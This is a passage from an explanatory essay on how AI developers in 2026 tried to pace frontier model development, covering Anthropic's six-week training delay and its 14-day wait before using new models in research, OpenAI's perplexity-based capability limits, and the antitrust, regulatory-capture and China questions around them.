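But antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, publishing its safety methods or letting evaluators in. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that binds them all, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an agreement. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, allows the government to approve voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Trump's signature on the accord doesn't give the companies this protection.

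Antitrust law explains why the companies haven't agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, but it isn't an excuse for any one of them not to slow down on its own. Competition is the obstacle to that, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Besides signing the accord, Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and moved staff to safety work. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced further steps along with the pause in general releases of new advanced models.

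In the most important of these steps, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait longer if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large collection of text. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay lasts until at least January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no particular incident prompted the decision.

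Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. The financial cost is probably modest for a company of its size, because Anthropic keeps selling its current models and loses only the revenue a new one would have added. If that were a tenth of its total revenue, at August's annual rate of $65 billion, six weeks would cost about $750 million, nearly four times the maximum value of the defence contract it lost in February.

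Investors didn't visibly punish Anthropic for the delay. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days before the announcement, and its shares fell below their offer price within a week of the debut. By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Other news also moved the price, so this doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

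Outsiders can't easily check when the training run would otherwise have started. A shortage of chips or a late research result could also delay a run, and a company could present that delay as caution. Embedded evaluators could settle this question if Anthropic let them publish what they saw. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing breaks down if companies can race unseen. Evaluators could solve that problem too, but only if competitors also let them in.

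If the delay was what Anthropic says it was, it seems at odds with the company's reasoning in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause partly because less careful rivals would carry on. Its current policy probably didn't require a delay, given how close OpenAI was, but the company slowed down anyway for a limited time.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

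The effect of the wait depends on how useful the new model is to researchers. Suppose the new model would let them work *k* times as fast as the old one. During the 14 days they continue at the old speed, so they fall behind by 14 × (*k* − 1) days of work at that speed. With the new model, that work takes 14 × (*k* − 1)/*k* days.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay caused by a 14-day wait |
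|---|---|
| **1.2 times as fast** | 2.3 days |
| **Twice as fast** | 7 days |
| **Ten times as fast** | 12.6 days |

A company that produces such a model every six months, each making research 1.2 times as fast, would lose just over 1 per cent of its time. If AI became so good at research that a much better model appeared every two weeks, the wait would cut the pace roughly in half. The rule therefore slows Anthropic little now but could matter a great deal in the situation Amodei fears most, provided the company still follows it then. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

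### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

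Such limits need a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. If it always gives the correct next word a probability of one-quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. When the probabilities given to the correct words vary, perplexity is 1 divided by their geometric mean, so lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is attractive because it takes little computation and tends to fall smoothly as companies train models with more computing power and text.

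Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

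Kaplan's last objection is serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more dangerous. The missile freeze of 1972 had the same flaw, because it limited launchers but not warheads.

Raw perplexity scores are also hard to compare, because companies' models divide text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose one model predicts four letters at a time with a perplexity of 4, and another predicts two letters at a time with a perplexity of 2. The second needs two predictions to cover the same four letters, and 2 × 2 is 4, so the models are equally good. Companies can correct for this by measuring performance per letter, but they would have to agree on the method and the texts.

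OpenAI gives up nothing under its proposal until competitors accept it, and an agreement to cap the quality of products could easily violate antitrust law unless the government authorized it. Anthropic gave up a little more with Kaplan's reply, which gave competitors some information about its models. The exchange is still useful because two close rivals began to argue in public about how to measure a common limit, which they would need to do before anyone could enforce one.

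### Whether anyone else slowed down

The pledges had little visible effect on releases. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, two months after Amodei's first essay. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored about twice as high as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of paid freelance work. Anthropic announced its pause three weeks after moving ahead on at least one measure, when it had less to lose by waiting. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way.

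OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that the model matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. The delays at OpenAI that Parrack described came from setbacks rather than a deliberate policy of pacing. Altman did say that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

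Google and xAI were still competing on speed. In an interview published the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Amodei had named the same process as a main reason to slow down. Musk had agreed with Amodei in September, but on 10 November he predicted that xAI's Grok 5 would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

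Meta signed the accord but has shown little evidence of slowing down. It planned to make up to $145 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Chinese developers made no comparable pledge, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra on one index in October.

These releases don't prove the pledges were empty. Companies decide to train a model months before they release it, so the models released in October and November mostly reflect decisions made before the essay. A slowdown that began in September would show up first in training runs, which companies usually keep secret. But Musk and Kavukcuoglu were talking about current work and future plans, and neither sounded as if he was trying to slow down.

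Employees may have put more pressure on the companies than rivals did. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) reported that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. A company that ignores such people can lose them to a competitor, so competition for staff may favour caution here.

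### The race to the top

In his second essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. For example, whether somebody can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developer built and how well the developer tested them.

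He accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but believes that a race to the top can counteract it. In a race to the top, competitors raise a standard in turn because recruits, customers or the public reward whoever leads on it. His main evidence is from hiring, where he says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the press.

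The mechanism is plausible, because a small number of researchers are extremely valuable to these companies and can easily move. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he doesn't say which practices spread or how far. A competitor can be interested in a practice without funding it. And recruits can tell whether a company publishes safety research, but not whether it will allow enough time for testing before a launch two years later.

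Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring effect but suspects it could mislead companies. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered, and that exaggeration then reaches its competitors. His larger objection is that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to raise safety standards and one to build the strongest models. The second encourages other companies to build stronger models too, and Mowshowitz thinks the safety standard at the "top" is still woefully inadequate. He sees little reason to run both races, since a company can also set an example from second place.

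Amodei admits this tension but says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes leaves it little choice.

The history of safety policies supports both sides. Rivals copied Anthropic's policy within months, as Amodei's theory predicts, but all three companies later weakened their promises by adding exceptions that apply when competitors are less careful.

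### A bid for favourable rules

Amodei's critics in Washington think Anthropic wants rules that favour it. Sacks accused the company in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an effort to get rules that protect established companies instead of the public. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, also reads the recent calls for a slowdown as a bid for favourable regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made the same charge about an earlier essay by Amodei. It compared his proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so costly that cheaper generic drugs never reach the market. It objected particularly to restrictions on open models, which compete with Anthropic's.

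Amodei's November proposals would cost small developers a larger share of their revenue if they applied to everyone. A hypothetical $20 million audit would take 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, but 20 per cent for a company with revenue of $100 million. A pre-release test that blocks dangerous models would also burden open models most, because their developers can't restrict them after release. California and New York avoid much of the cost problem by exempting smaller companies from the main safety duties in their laws.

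But the proposals include measures that a company seeking easy rules would be unlikely to request. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to Ortutay, the government would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Those thresholds would affect the leading companies first. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening the existing right to sue AI companies for harm. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees with him on both points.

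The charge of regulatory capture also doesn't explain why Anthropic delayed its own training run while its competitors were free to continue, unless it expected the delay to help bring about laws from which it would gain more than it lost by waiting.

### How much time the companies can gain without China

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown by American companies would be too small a step without China. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. By the AI Futures Project's estimates of the American lead, the United States would easily stay ahead through Anthropic's six weeks, but slowing down alone would gain about a year at most before Chinese companies caught up. Gaining two years would require an agreement with China or an advantage in computing power as lasting as the one Parrack describes.

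Amodei supports talks with China and has praised the new channel for reporting incidents, but he also wants to keep American export controls. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei backs three bills on these controls and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If the controls work, they give American companies more time. But they also make it harder to persuade China to accept an agreement that leaves it behind, which is Salib's objection.

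*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. The American government isn't seeking such an agreement for now. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, so the third step of Amodei's plan lacks the supporter it most needs.
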